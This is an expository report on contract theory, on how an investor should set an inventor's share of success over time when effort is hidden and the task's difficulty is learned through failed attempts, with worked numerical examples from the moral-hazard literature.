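# Designing pay over time when effort is hidden and the difficulty of the task is learned

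## Paying for a task that may be easy or hard: the problem and its terms

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal (she), pays another, the agent (he), to do a job but cannot see how he does it. His unseen choices create an incentive problem that economists call moral hazard. In the simplest models, he acts once and she pays him based on the result.

Research and invention do not fit that pattern well. The work lasts for months or years and may end in a single success or in nothing, and at the start neither party knows whether the task is easy or hard. Each month without success is slightly more evidence that it is hard. The principal therefore has to decide both how large a reward to promise and whether a success in the third year should earn the agent more or less than the same success in the first.

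### An investor and an inventor

Suppose an investor backs an inventor who is trying to make a new battery material. If he finds one that works, it will be worth £1 million, and everyone will be able to see that he has found it. The investor cannot see whether he spent the week in the laboratory or what he tried there, so she has to pay him for success rather than for effort. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a contract of this kind between an investor and an entrepreneur. Success comes at most once and ends the project. The investor promises the entrepreneur a share α(t) of its value if it comes at date t, and nothing if it never comes.

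Both parties discount the future at a rate r, so a pound due in a year is worth e^(−r) pounds today, or about 90 pence if r = 0.1. The inventor has no money to lose, and she can never make him pay her anything. This limited liability means that the share can fall to zero but not below it.

Commitment is the principal's ability to bind herself today to the whole pay schedule α(t). It lets her promise the agent 20 per cent for a success in the third year, and he can rely on that promise. Without commitment, she can offer only a spot contract, which covers just the present moment, and he has to guess what she will offer next.

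### Why she cannot sell him the task

If the inventor were rich, the investor could charge him a price at the start and let him keep the whole £1 million. He would then bear all the cost of the work and collect all the benefit, so he would make the same choices as an owner, and she would have no reason to watch him. Similarly, Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring the actions of a risk-neutral agent, one who cares about the average amount of money he gets and not about its spread.

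To see what the price would be, suppose for now that both parties know how hard the task is. Full-time work brings success at a rate of λ = 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years. A year of it costs the inventor £100,000 in earnings given up elsewhere, so his effort cost is γ = 0.1 when the value of success counts as 1. The expected value of the project, net of his effort and discounted to today, is

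$$\frac{\lambda-\gamma}{r+\lambda}=\frac{0.5-0.1}{0.1+0.5}\approx 0.667,$$

or £667,000. That is the most he would pay for it, and he does not have it. An offer to pay her later out of the winnings does not help, because he would then keep only part of the success and they would be back to a contract with a share. Nor can she fine him for failing. As Wu points out, limited liability is in the model precisely to rule out the sale. If she hands over the full value of success without a price, he behaves like an owner and she earns nothing.

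### What can come early or late

Writers on contracts use "frontloaded" and "backloaded" to mean at least four different things, so writers who seem to disagree are sometimes discussing different things.

"Frontloaded" and "backloaded" can describe how the share promised for success changes with the date of success. If the investor promises the inventor 30 per cent for a success this year and 20 per cent for a success next year, she has frontloaded his share, though she pays nothing in either year unless he succeeds. The words can also describe the timing of payments, as when an employer pays a high wage now and a lower one later. This timing hardly matters to the inventor, because he is risk-neutral and discounts at the same rate as the investor. If she pays his reward in ten instalments with interest, he is no better or worse off than if she pays it all at once.

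A further use concerns the agent's continuation value, which is the pay he can now expect from the rest of the contract, less the burden of his remaining effort. This value can fall while his share rises, because a larger share of a success he now thinks very unlikely may be worth very little. Finally, effort itself can come early or late. In one version of Wu's model, where difficulty is unknown and the only hidden choice is whether to work, the agent works at full effort from the start and, if there is a cutoff, stops for good when he reaches it. His effort comes as early as possible, yet his share rises the whole time he is working.

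Unless otherwise qualified, a frontloaded share in this report is one that falls over time until success, and a backloaded share is one that rises over the same period. The report uses separate terms for wages, continuation values and effort.

### The flat share when difficulty is known

In the simplest case, the inventor is risk-neutral, his success rate is known, and his only hidden choice is whether to work. Over a short spell of full effort, he succeeds with probability λ and bears a cost γ, both per unit of time. If success earned him a share α and he lost nothing else by succeeding, he would work whenever αλ ≥ γ, or equivalently α ≥ γ/λ. With the numbers above, γ/λ is 20 per cent, or £200,000. This is also his expected cost of effort before he succeeds, two years at £100,000 a year.

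But success does cost him something else, because it ends the project. Write V for his continuation value. By working he gets a chance to trade V for α, so he works only if

$$\lambda\,(\alpha - V)\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

This condition differs from the simpler one by the value of waiting, which is what he can gain by shirking now and keeping the chance of a reward later. With a constant share of exactly γ/λ, the value of waiting is zero. Each day's expected reward just covers that day's effort, so V is zero and he loses nothing by succeeding today.

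Suppose the investor wants to reward persistence and promises 20 per cent in the first year and 30 per cent from then on. At the start of the second year, the rest of the contract is worth (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1)/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.083 to him, or £83,000. If he succeeds in the first year, he gets £200,000 but loses that prospect. The £200,000 was only just enough to make him work before, so he now does nothing for a year and starts work when the 30 per cent begins. Because of the higher share promised later, she would have to offer him about 27.5 per cent at the start of the first year and 28.3 per cent by its end to keep him working.

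A share that falls over time does not help her either, which leaves the flat share. If she promises 30 per cent and then 20, he works throughout, but she gives him an extra tenth of any first-year success for effort she could have had without it. If she promises 20 per cent and then 10, he stops working when the share drops.

Wu derives a formula that has this result as a special case. Let h(s) be the hazard rate at date s, the expected rate of success per unit of effort given that none has come so far. The incentive cost, the constant share that would just induce the agent to bring the work to that point, is γ/h(s). The optimal share is a discounted average of incentive costs from the present onwards:

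$$\alpha(t)=\int_t^{\infty} r\,e^{-r(s-t)}\,\frac{\gamma}{h(s)}\,ds .$$

When everyone knows the rate, h(s) equals λ at every date, and the average of a constant is the constant: α(t) = γ/λ.

In this benchmark, the investor keeps 80 per cent of a success whose expected discounted value is λ/(r + λ) ≈ 0.833, so she earns 0.667, or £667,000. She would have asked the same price for the project if the inventor could have bought it. Limited liability therefore costs her nothing, because the lowest share at which he will work is also enough to make him work full time, and it leaves him no surplus. Once the hazard rate falls as failures accumulate, waiting becomes valuable to him and she has to pay for it. If he also chooses a level of effort, such as how many approaches to open, a small share gets only a cautious search, and she has to pay more for a bolder one.

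### A risk-averse agent with a wage at every date

Most of the standard theory of moral hazard over time is about a different worker. He produces output in every period, draws a wage in every period and dislikes risk. William Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard* (1985) treats two periods. Effort in the first leaves no mark on output in the second, the agent cannot borrow or save, and the second wage may depend on both results. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two outputs, w₁ and w₂ for the wages, and u for the agent's utility from a wage. At the optimum,

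$$\frac{1}{u'(w_1(q_1))}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u'(w_2(q_1,q_2))}\;\middle|\;q_1\right].$$

Here u′(w) is the extra utility the agent gets from one more pound, so 1/u′(w) is the number of pounds the principal must spend to give him one more unit of utility. The condition therefore equates the cost of providing that unit in the first period with the expected cost of providing it in the second. Georgiadis gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems*. Suppose the principal takes a little utility away from the agent in the first period and gives him the same amount back in the second, whatever the second output is. His total utility and his incentives to work stay the same. If this swap saved the principal money, the original contract was not optimal. The same is true if it lost her money, because the opposite swap would then save some.

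The contract therefore has memory, meaning that the second wage depends on the first output as well as the second. If it depended only on the second output, the right-hand side would be the same for every q₁. The first wage would then have to be constant, and the agent would have no reason to work in the first period. So the principal spreads the reward for a good first result over both periods, which suits an agent who dislikes large swings in his wage.

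Rogerson's condition does not determine whether the average wage rises or falls over time. Suppose utility is the square root of the wage, and after a good first result the agent gets 100 today and either 144 or 64 tomorrow, with equal chances. The square roots are 10 today and 12 or 8 tomorrow, which average 10, so the condition holds even though the average wage rises from 100 to 104. The average wage would stay level with logarithmic utility and fall with utility −1/w, where w is the wage. Sannikov (2007; journal version 2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*, points out more generally that a wide variety of wage paths satisfy the condition.

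In all three cases, though, the agent would like to save part of today's wage, and the principal does not want him to, because savings would make him respond less to the next bonus. Georgiadis therefore describes the contract as frontloaded, meaning that the agent consumes more in the first period than he would choose to. Wu cites the same paper among the classic cases of *backloaded* incentives. Both descriptions are fair, because Georgiadis compares the timing of consumption with the agent's own preference, while Wu describes how the principal defers rewards for today's effort.

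With many periods, a contract that depends on the whole history of output soon becomes unmanageable. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, found that the principal can replace the history with one number, the expected utility she currently owes the agent, and that the long problem then reduces to a static one. Georgiadis works through a version with two output levels. Let output be high with probability π₁ if the agent works and π₀ if he shirks, let γ again be his effort cost and let β be the weight he puts on the next period. If u_H and u_L are his utility from today's wage after high and low output, and U_H and U_L the future utility she promises him in each case, he works when

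$$(u_H+\beta U_H)-(u_L+\beta U_L)\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{\pi_1-\pi_0}.$$

The right side is the cost of effort divided by the difference effort makes, as γ/λ was for the inventor. On the left side, a promise about the future motivates the agent in the same way as a wage today. At the optimum the principal uses both, so a good result raises both the agent's present wage and his prospects.

Sannikov moves this to continuous time, where the agent's continuation value W follows

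$$dW = r\,\big(W-u(w)+g(a)\big)\,dt + r\,Y\,(dX-a\,dt).$$

Here w is the wage, a the recommended effort, g(a) its cost and dX the output at that moment. The second term provides the incentive, because output above expectation raises W and output below it lowers W, in proportion to Y. If the agent can only work at level a or not at all, the smallest Y that gets him to work is g(a)/a, which is again the ratio of cost to effect. The first term tracks what the principal owes, which grows with interest and shrinks as she pays it off, so W tends to rise when she pays little now relative to what she owes. Sannikov calls such wages backloaded. W drifts towards values at which incentives cost less to provide, and a worker who has better outside options or may be promoted gets more backloaded wages.

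Future pay can serve as an incentive even when the agent is not risk-averse. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* presents a two-period model with a risk-neutral agent who has no wealth. The principal has him work harder in the second period after a first-period success than after a failure. The second-period incentives also motivate effort in the first period by rewarding success and punishing failure.

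In all these models, the relationship continues after a good result, so expected future pay can be part of the reward for success. In the inventor's case, success ends both the project and any further pay he could have expected from the contract. Promising him later pay therefore gives him a reason to delay, as the investor found when she offered 30 per cent from the second year.

### When promises about later dates add nothing

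Binding promises are hard to make, but the principal can sometimes do without them. In *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990) give conditions under which a series of short contracts does as well as one long contract. In *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, Salanie and Rey (1990) prove a related result for short contracts that the parties can renegotiate.

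One condition is common knowledge of future technology, meaning that whenever the parties agree on new terms, both know what a unit of effort will produce from then on.

Another has to do with saving. In Rogerson's model the principal is also the agent's only bank, which is a reason for a long contract that has little to do with effort. The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* take away this reason by letting the agent save where the principal can see it. The problem then splits into two, incentives and the smoothing of consumption, and she can run the whole arrangement as a string of spot contracts with wages that ignore history. Secret saving spoils this. An agent who means to work saves a different amount from one who means to shirk, and once he has saved, the parties will usually see a gain in rewriting the contract. (Exponential utility, under which wealth does not affect the taste for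 risk, is the exception.)

The plan must also contain no threat that both parties would later prefer to drop. If the investor says she will close the project after two years, but both would then gain by continuing, only commitment makes the deadline believable.

The flat-share benchmark passes these tests. When everyone knows the success rate and past effort has no lasting effect, the problem is the same every day. The investor can offer γ/λ for that day alone, and the inventor works because he expects nothing better the next day.

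Unknown difficulty breaks the common-knowledge condition. Suppose the inventor secretly idles for six months. The investor sees no success and concludes that the task is probably hard, but the inventor knows that nobody has really tried it. This is belief manipulation, and the two now disagree about what a unit of effort will produce. Wu shows that the condition can also fail without learning. If the agent secretly chooses how many approaches to open, one who has opened more has a better chance of success from then on, and only he knows it.

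### What the designer has to ask

The agent may hide whether he works, how many approaches he has opened, or whether he has spent the project's money on himself. Wu finds that the share rises when the difficulty is unknown and the agent hides only whether he works. The share falls when the difficulty is known and the choice of approaches is hidden.

If both parties know the success rate, they learn nothing new from another month without success, and the incentive cost stays at γ/λ. If they do not know it, the hazard rate drops with each failed month of work. How much either of them learns also depends on whether the investor sees only the final success or some output along the way.

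The design of pay over time depends on who can commit to future terms. An investor who promises the inventor a falling share may not want to keep that promise when the time comes. Limited liability also matters. In *The Curse of Long Horizons (2020)*, neither side knows how hard the job is and the employer can offer only short contracts. Because the worker has no limited liability and the employer has all the bargaining power, she never pays him more than his outside option. An inventor protected by limited liability can earn more.

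So far, the inventor and the investor have started with the same information, and he has come to know more than she does only by hiding what he did. He may instead know from the start how able he is or how promising the material looks. He can then earn an information rent, which is pay above what he needs to take part, and the investor has to decide how much of this rent to pay to find out what he knows.

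## Working out what a lack of success says about difficulty

Suppose the investor and the inventor initially think the battery material is as likely to be easy to find as hard. If it is easy, full-time work brings success at a rate of λ_E = 2 a year, an average wait of six months. If it is hard, the rate is λ_H = 0.5, which they both took as known in the earlier example. The inventor works for a year and finds nothing.

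A thousand such projects, 500 easy and 500 hard, show what they should now believe. If success comes at a constant rate λ, the chance of working full-time for z years without success is e^(−λz). After one year, about 68 of the easy projects and 303 of the hard ones are still unsolved, so only 18 per cent of the remaining projects are easy. After two years the numbers are 9 and 184, and the easy share is below 5 per cent. The share falls because most of the easy projects have succeeded and left the group, not because any project has become harder.

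Bayes' rule does this count for any starting belief. If p₀ is the initial probability that the task is easy, the probability after effort z without success is

$$p(z)=\frac{p_0\,e^{-\lambda_E z}}{p_0\,e^{-\lambda_E z}+(1-p_0)\,e^{-\lambda_H z}} .$$

Each year of work without success multiplies the odds on "easy", p/(1 − p), by e^(−(λ_E−λ_H)), which here is about 0.22. The belief changes only when the inventor works, so if the inventor takes six months off and the investor knows it, neither of them learns anything about the difficulty during that time.

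### How fast the hazard rate falls

The hazard rate is the average of the two possible rates, weighted by the current belief, h(z) = p(z)λ_E + (1 − p(z))λ_H. In the example, it starts at 1.25 and falls to about 0.77 after one year of work and 0.57 after two.

Differentiating Bayes' rule gives the speed at which the belief falls, p′(z) = −(λ_E − λ_H) p(1 − p). Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, derive the same equation for a group of players who watch one another's experiments, with the group's total effort in place of one person's. The hazard rate moves λ_E − λ_H times as fast as the belief, so

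$$h'(z)=-(\lambda_E-\lambda_H)^2\,p(z)\,(1-p(z)) .$$

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the success rate under the current belief. The same holds for any number of possible rates, because h(z) = E[λe^(−λz)]/E[e^(−λz)] and its derivative is h² − E[λ² | no success so far]. Wu uses this fact to prove that the share rises when the agent hides only whether he works.

So the hazard rate falls fastest when the parties are most unsure. With an even prior, the variance is 0.5625 at the start and about 0.10 after two years, when they are nearly certain that the task is hard and another month without success barely changes their belief. If they start out 90 per cent sure that the task is easy, the hazard rate at first falls at only 0.20 a year. The fall speeds up for about a year and a half, until they think the task is equally likely to be easy or hard, and then slows.

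The incentive cost γ/h rises as h falls. With the inventor's effort cost of γ = 0.1, it is 8 per cent at the start, 13 per cent after a year and 17.5 per cent after two. It approaches the 20 per cent of the known-rate example but never exceeds it.

### A slow task and an impossible one

A hard task may be merely slow, or it may have no solution at all. The same formula covers an impossible task with λ_H = 0, but the numbers come out very differently:

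| Years of work without success | Belief in "easy", λ_H = 0.5 | Hazard rate, λ_H = 0.5 | Belief in "easy", λ_H = 0 | Hazard rate, λ_H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If a hard task is only slow, the hazard rate never drops below 0.5. The expected value of a year of work then stays well above its cost of 0.1, and an inventor who owned the project would carry on indefinitely. If a hard task is impossible, the hazard rate falls toward zero, passing 0.1 after about a year and a half of work, when even an owner would give up. This matters for contracts because, in the second case, there may be no share large enough to make further work worthwhile.

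The two cases also differ in what a success would reveal, although this matters only if the work continues afterwards. In an earlier model by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), a bad project never succeeds, so one success proves the project good. In Keller and Rady's model, bad projects occasionally succeed, so one success only makes it more likely that the project is good. With the inventor's numbers, a success after a year without one would raise the belief that the task is easy from 0.18 to 0.47 if hard tasks are slow, and to certainty if they are impossible.

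### The difficulty of the task and the ability of the agent

The algebra and numbers above would be the same if the unknown were the inventor's ability rather than the task's difficulty, with λ_E as the rate of a gifted inventor and λ_H as the rate of a mediocre one.

If the inventor turns out to be gifted, he is worth more to every other investor too, whereas learning that one material is hard to find barely changes his prospects elsewhere. In Holmström's 1982 model of career concerns, the market pays a worker according to what it believes about his talent. He has no bonus contract and works partly to look talented in the future. By contrast, in V. Bhaskar's paper *Dynamic Moral Hazard*, which shares its title with the lecture notes mentioned earlier, the uncertainty concerns the job rather than the agent's general talent, so a contract has to provide the incentives.

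*The Curse of Long Horizons* connects the two cases with one parameter, Λ. The agent's outside option is worth Λ if the state is good and nothing if it is bad, so its expected value is μΛ when the public assigns probability μ to the good state. If Λ is small, a bad result barely lowers the agent's outside option, and the prospect of future dealings with the principal tempts him to shirk. If Λ is large enough, a bad reputation hurts him more than a pessimistic principal helps him, and the future gives him a reason to work, as in Holmström's model. Many real projects probably fall between these cases, since an inventor whose battery project fails may also lose some of his reputation.

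### When the agent has not really tried

Both parties can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree, because the formula depends on effort, z, which the investor does not see. She has to calculate with the effort she expects instead.

The inventor might instead secretly idle for the whole first year. If she expects full-time work, she lowers her belief in "easy" from 0.50 to 0.18, while his stays at 0.50. She now thinks a unit of effort succeeds at a rate of 0.77, and he thinks 1.25. If he then works through the second year and still finds nothing, her belief falls to 0.05 and his to 0.18. His odds on "easy" remain about four and a half times hers for as long as the project lasts, because she has counted one more year of failed work than he has. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as both approach zero.

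Her reasoning is sound. If she had expected him to idle, she would have learned nothing from the year, and they would still agree about the task's difficulty. Their beliefs diverge only when he does less than she expects, which is why he is tempted to do less. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes the same belief manipulation.

In *The Curse of Long Horizons*, the result holds for any finite list of output signals, not just a single success, provided that whatever is good news about the task is also good news about effort. Under that condition, the principal cannot tell an easy task from a hard-working agent. If she believes he worked when he shirked, she is on average more pessimistic about the task than he is after seeing the output.

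A small example shows why the principal's average belief moves when the agent shirks. Suppose an agent who works succeeds this month with probability 0.8 if the task is easy and 0.4 if it is hard, while an agent who shirks succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. Both initially think easy and hard are equally likely. If the principal assumes he worked, she raises her probability that the task is easy to 0.67 after a success and lowers it to 0.25 after a failure. If he did work, he succeeds 60 per cent of the time and her belief averages 0.50, where it started. If he shirked, he succeeds only 20 per cent of the time and her belief averages 0.33. The agent knows he shirked, so his own belief still averages 0.50. He is more optimistic than she is even after a success, because success without effort is stronger evidence that the task is easy than success with effort.

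The condition on signals matters because a principal who could test the difficulty separately, say by having an independent laboratory try the same material, could correct her belief without knowing what the agent did. If she can't run such a test, the agent can profit from her pessimism, and how much he profits depends on how long her promises bind her.

### Several approaches when the difficulty is known

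So far, the inventor has had only one way to work. In practice he would choose among many compounds, and a year without success might mean either that he picked a poor one or that the whole class is unpromising. Wu first studies this problem without a principal, so the agent keeps the full value of success, set to 1, and bears all the costs.

At any moment he can pay a cost c to think up a new approach. Each approach is valid with probability ν₀, independently of the others, but he cannot tell which are valid. He has one unit of effort at each moment, which he can divide among the approaches he has thought up. Effort on a valid approach brings success at rate λ_E or λ_H, depending on the difficulty of the task, and effort on an invalid one never succeeds. Effort has no cost other than delay, and he discounts the future at rate r.

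Take first a task whose rate λ he knows. After effort K on an approach without success, he believes it valid with probability

$$\nu(K)=\frac{\nu_0e^{-\lambda K}}{\nu_0e^{-\lambda K}+1-\nu_0}.$$

His best plan is to give each approach the same amount of effort, T, and then open another. The threshold T solves

$$\frac{\nu_0\,\frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(r+\lambda)T}\right)-c}{1-e^{-rT}\left(1-\nu_0+\nu_0e^{-\lambda T}\right)}=\frac{\lambda\,\nu(T)}{r+\lambda\,\nu(T)} .$$

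The left side is the value of starting afresh. Its numerator is the expected return on one new approach minus its cost, and its denominator accounts for the chance that he will have to start afresh again. The right side is what the current approach would be worth if its present rate of success lasted forever. He switches to a new approach when the two sides are equal.

With ν₀ = 0.75, c = 0.1 and r = 1, the threshold is about 0.79 if λ = 2 and 1.53 if λ = 1. An agent who knows that valid approaches succeed slowly gives each approach more time. A higher cost of new approaches also raises the threshold.

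As the agent becomes more impatient, T first falls and then rises. With λ = 1 and c = 0.2, T is about 2.9 at r = 0.1, 2.4 at r = 1 and 3.2 at r = 2. A very patient agent lingers because he gains little from a faster success, while a very impatient one lingers to put off the cost c.

The agent never goes back to an approach he has dropped. Its chance of being valid depends only on the effort he has put into it, so that chance does not change while he works on other approaches. Each new approach is as promising as the first one was.

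### Several approaches when the difficulty is unknown

Now the agent is unsure whether the rate is λ_E = 2 or λ_H = 1, with even odds and the other numbers as before. Wu calculates that the agent works only on approach 1 until time 1.06, then only on approach 2 until time 2.12, when both have had equal effort. The agent then divides his effort equally between the two until time 2.25, when he opens a third.

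The reason is that he learns about approach 1 while working on approach 2. When he leaves approach 1, he thinks there is a 0.41 probability that it is valid and a 0.60 probability that the task is hard. By time 2.12, approach 2 has not succeeded either, and his probability that the task is hard has risen to 0.69. A valid approach could easily have gone this long without success on a hard task, so he counts the failure of approach 1 a little less against it, and his probability that it is valid has risen to 0.43.

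This does not make approach 1 more likely to succeed soon. Wu notes that its expected rate of success always falls while the agent works on another approach, because the agent's growing belief that the task is hard outweighs the better opinion of the approach. Here the rate falls only from about 0.518 to 0.516, while the starting rate of a fresh approach falls from 1.05 to 0.98. Since approach 1 has lost less of its value, the agent would rather give it a little more time than pay 0.1 for a replacement.

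Wu's general result has two parts. Whenever the agent is not opening an approach, he works on those that have had the least effort so far. These are the likeliest to be valid whether the task is easy or hard, and moving effort towards them brings success forward in both cases. The effort each approach must have received before he opens another also rises as he opens more. With n approaches open, the threshold T_n is the smallest solution of

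$$p_0\,S_E(T_n)^n\,\varphi_E(T_n)+(1-p_0)\,S_H(T_n)^n\,\varphi_H(T_n)=0 .$$

Here S_E(K) = 1 − ν₀ + ν₀e^(−λ_E K) is the probability that effort K on an approach produces no success when the task is easy, and S_H(K) is the same probability when it is hard. The terms φ_E and φ_H measure what he gains on an easy or hard task by waiting a moment longer before opening the next approach. Each is positive below the threshold he would use if he knew the difficulty, and negative above it. The solution therefore lies between those two thresholds, 0.79 and 1.53. As n grows, the probability of having failed on every approach shrinks faster for an easy task than for a hard one, so the weight shifts to φ_H and the thresholds rise from 1.06 to about 1.13 and then 1.21.

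### Why the agent may never give up

If hard tasks are slow but not impossible, growing pessimism never stops the search for good. Wu shows that the agent keeps opening new approaches as long as he has not succeeded, even where he would never have started had he known that the task was hard. In one of Wu's simulations, the rates are 2 and 0.25 and a new approach costs 0.2. A single approach to a task known to be hard would return only 0.15, so the agent starts only because the task may be easy.

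This happens because the agent's belief that the task is hard can return to where it began. If the rates are again 2 and 1 and he keeps to approach 1 without success, that belief climbs from 0.50 to about 0.60, then falls to 0.53 after three units of effort and 0.505 after five. By then a valid approach would almost certainly have succeeded on either kind of task, so he concludes that the approach is flawed. A flawed approach fails on easy and hard tasks alike, so its failure is no evidence about difficulty. Likewise, if he works long enough on any fixed number of approaches without success, he returns to his original belief about the task, at which a new approach was worth trying.

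He usually opens the next approach before the belief has drifted all the way back. In the example with rates of 2 and 1, he puts the probability that the task is hard at 0.60 when he opens the second approach, 0.69 at the third and 0.77 at the fourth.

If hard tasks are impossible, the belief does not return to the prior, because even a valid approach fails forever on an impossible task. Exhausting an approach therefore remains evidence that the task is impossible. With ν₀ = 0.75 and an even prior, the belief in "impossible" tends to 0.80 if one approach fails forever and to 0.94 if two do. With λ_E = 2, a third approach would then return about 0.03 and cost 0.1. Wu proves that in this case there is a maximum number of approaches the agent will open. Since work is free in Wu's model, the agent then divides his effort among the approaches he has already opened.

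An agent can go back to old approaches without learning about difficulty. Wu points out that this can happen on a task of known difficulty if some approaches look better than others from the start, because the agent uses up the promising ones and then expects less from the rest. In Carnehl and Schneider (2023), it results from a deadline. Wu's own result is fairly robust to how one defines difficulty. The thresholds still rise when each approach has its own success rate, drawn from a better distribution if the task is easy, as long as the agent should be more patient with each approach on a task known to be hard than on one known to be easy.

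An investor who watches such a search from outside must guess how the inventor divided his time between approaches, as well as whether he worked. Suppose, with rates of 2 and 1, that she expects him to have tried two approaches equally by time 2.12. She then thinks the task is hard with probability 0.69. If he has secretly spent all that time on the first approach, he puts the probability at 0.57, so they disagree about the task even though he worked throughout.

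## Setting the share when the hidden choice is whether to work

Suppose the inventor has a single method. Both parties know that it will eventually succeed if he keeps working, but they don't know whether the task is easy or hard. He can hide only whether he works, and the investor can commit to the whole schedule α(t). Wu shows how to calculate the rising share that is best for the investor.

The agent chooses at each moment how much effort to put in, from none to full time, at a cost of γ per unit. Wu assumes that γ is below λ_H, the success rate of a hard task, so even a hard task is worth the effort and an owner would work until he succeeded.

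The example keeps its success rates of λ_E = 2 and λ_H = 0.5 and its even odds. To make it easier to see how the share moves, we assume that a year of work now costs the inventor £200,000 (γ = 0.2) and that both parties discount heavily, at r = 1, so a pound due in a year is worth 37 pence today. The project would be worth £400,000 to an owner.

### Why covering his current cost is not enough

The investor first works out the incentive cost b(z) = γ/h(z), the smallest constant share that would keep the inventor working up to a total effort of z. In the example, this share is 16 per cent at the start, 26 per cent after a year of work and 35 per cent after two. It approaches 40 per cent as both parties become sure that the task is hard.

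The myopic bonus, as Li (2026) calls it in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, pays exactly b at each date, so that the expected reward always just covers the cost of effort. Li explains that this contract fails because an agent who secretly shirks stays more optimistic than one who has worked, so the later bonuses are worth more to him than the principal intended.

If the inventor idles for the first year, the share on offer rises to 26 per cent, and he still expects success at the original rate of 1.25. Working then brings him expected rewards of about 0.32 a year, against a cost of 0.2. His best plan is to idle for about eleven and a half months and then work full time until he succeeds. This plan is worth £18,000 to him, whereas working from the start is worth nothing. The investor can expect to earn only £135,000 from the contract she thought was the cheapest possible.

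### The share that keeps him working

To stop him waiting, she has to make it unprofitable to put off even a small piece of effort. Suppose he considers moving some effort from now to a moment dt later. If that effort would succeed, the delay raises his reward by α′dt, but it also makes him wait for the money, which costs him rα dt. He pays for the effort later too, which saves him rγ dt per unit. Since a unit of effort succeeds at rate h, he gains nothing by postponing it if

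$$h\,(r\alpha-\alpha')\ \ge\ r\gamma,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha-\frac{\alpha'}{r}\ \ge\ b .$$

An hour he skips and never makes up is like an hour he postpones again and again, so the same condition covers it.

The best contract makes the two sides equal at every date while he works. If T is the total effort she wants from him, and he works full time from the start, the solution is

$$\alpha(t)=\int_t^\infty r\,e^{-r(s-t)}\,b(\min\{s,T\})\,ds .$$

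This is the discounted average of incentive costs introduced earlier, with b held at its final level after he stops. The other solutions of α − α′/r = b rise or fall without limit, so they are ruled out because a share has to stay between zero and one.

With the example's numbers, the investor wants the inventor to work until he succeeds, so T is infinite. The share then develops as follows:

| Years of work without success | Hazard rate | Incentive cost | Share | Value of waiting |
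|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 16.0% | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 25.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 35.0% | 37.9% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 38.7% | 39.5% | 0.8% |

The last column is the difference between the share and the incentive cost. It equals the sum of all future increases in the incentive cost, each discounted back to the present:

$$\alpha(t)-b(t)=\int_t^\infty e^{-r(s-t)}\,b'(s)\,ds .$$

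At the start, the value of waiting is 8.6 per cent of the prize, or £86,000. Just under half of this arises because a success today would end a contract worth £41,000 to the inventor. The other £45,000 arises because failed effort makes him more pessimistic, which lowers the value of the rest of the contract. An inventor who idles avoids both losses, so today's share has to make up for them.

The equation can be rearranged as α′ = r(α − b), so the share rises whenever it exceeds b, the present incentive cost. The share is an average of present and future incentive costs, which never fall, so it cannot be below b. Wu shows that if λ_H is less than λ_E, the share rises strictly until the agent stops.

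How steeply it rises depends on how impatient the parties are. Li derives the same rule for a model with separate periods, in which the principal pays a bonus for success. Li's agent may also come across evidence that the project is promising, but the rule applies before he does so, in the version of the model where everyone can see such evidence. If δ is the weight on the next period, then

$$\text{bonus today}=(1-\delta)\times\text{incentive cost today}+\delta\times\text{bonus tomorrow}.$$

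In the last period the bonus equals the incentive cost, because an agent who shirks has no later bonus to wait for. If the parties do not discount (δ = 1), every bonus equals the last one. The agent would wait any length of time for a higher bonus, so the principal has to offer the highest one from the beginning.

The battery investor's share behaves the same way. If the discount rate is 0.1 instead of 1, the share starts at 37 per cent and rises by only three percentage points. It rises because hazard rates fall, but the investor can start it well below its final level only if the inventor dislikes waiting.

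### Checking every other plan he might follow

The condition above rules out small postponements, but a contract that deters these does not always deter larger deviations, such as the inventor idling for a year, working half-time, or stopping and starting.

Wu's proof deals with all of these together. Write K(t) for the total effort the contract asks for by date t, and Y(t) for the total he has really done. Let F(z) be the probability that effort z brings success, and let G(z) = γ∫₀ᶻ(1 − F(u))du be the expected cost of working up to z before discounting. Integration by parts turns his expected payoff from any plan into

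$$r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\Big[b(K(t))\,F(Y(t))-G(Y(t))\Big]dt .$$

The derivative of the bracket with respect to Y is f(Y)[b(K) − b(Y)], where f = F′. If he has done less than the contract requires, b(Y) is below b(K), so the derivative is positive and he would gain by having done more. If he has done more than required, the derivative is negative. His best total at each date is therefore K(t). The planned path gives him this total at every date, so no other pattern of work can make him better off.

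Idling for the first year, for example, would now reduce his expected surplus from £41,000 to £28,000, even if he worked full time afterwards.

### What the inventor's surplus costs her, and what a constant share would cost

The investor expects to earn £359,000 from the rising share, and the remaining £41,000 of the project's value goes to the inventor. She has to leave him that surplus because his effort is hidden and he cannot buy the project from her.

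A constant share looks simpler, and it removes the reason to wait. But then one number has to be high enough for the late stages, when he is pessimistic, and she pays that same number for early successes. The table compares four contracts, with both parties' expected gains discounted to the start:

| Share offered | What the inventor does | Investor earns | Inventor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 25% to 40% as above | Works until he succeeds | £359,000 | £41,000 |
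| Equals the current incentive cost | Idles for 11½ months, then works until he succeeds | £135,000 | £18,000 |
| Constant 40% | Works until he succeeds | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| Constant 28% | Works for 1.2 years, then gives up | £333,000 | £42,000 |

If the share must stay constant, the best she can do is 28 per cent. This leaves her £26,000 worse off than the rising share would, mostly because the inventor does less work. If she kept the share at its opening level of 24.6 per cent, he would give up even sooner, after just under eleven months.

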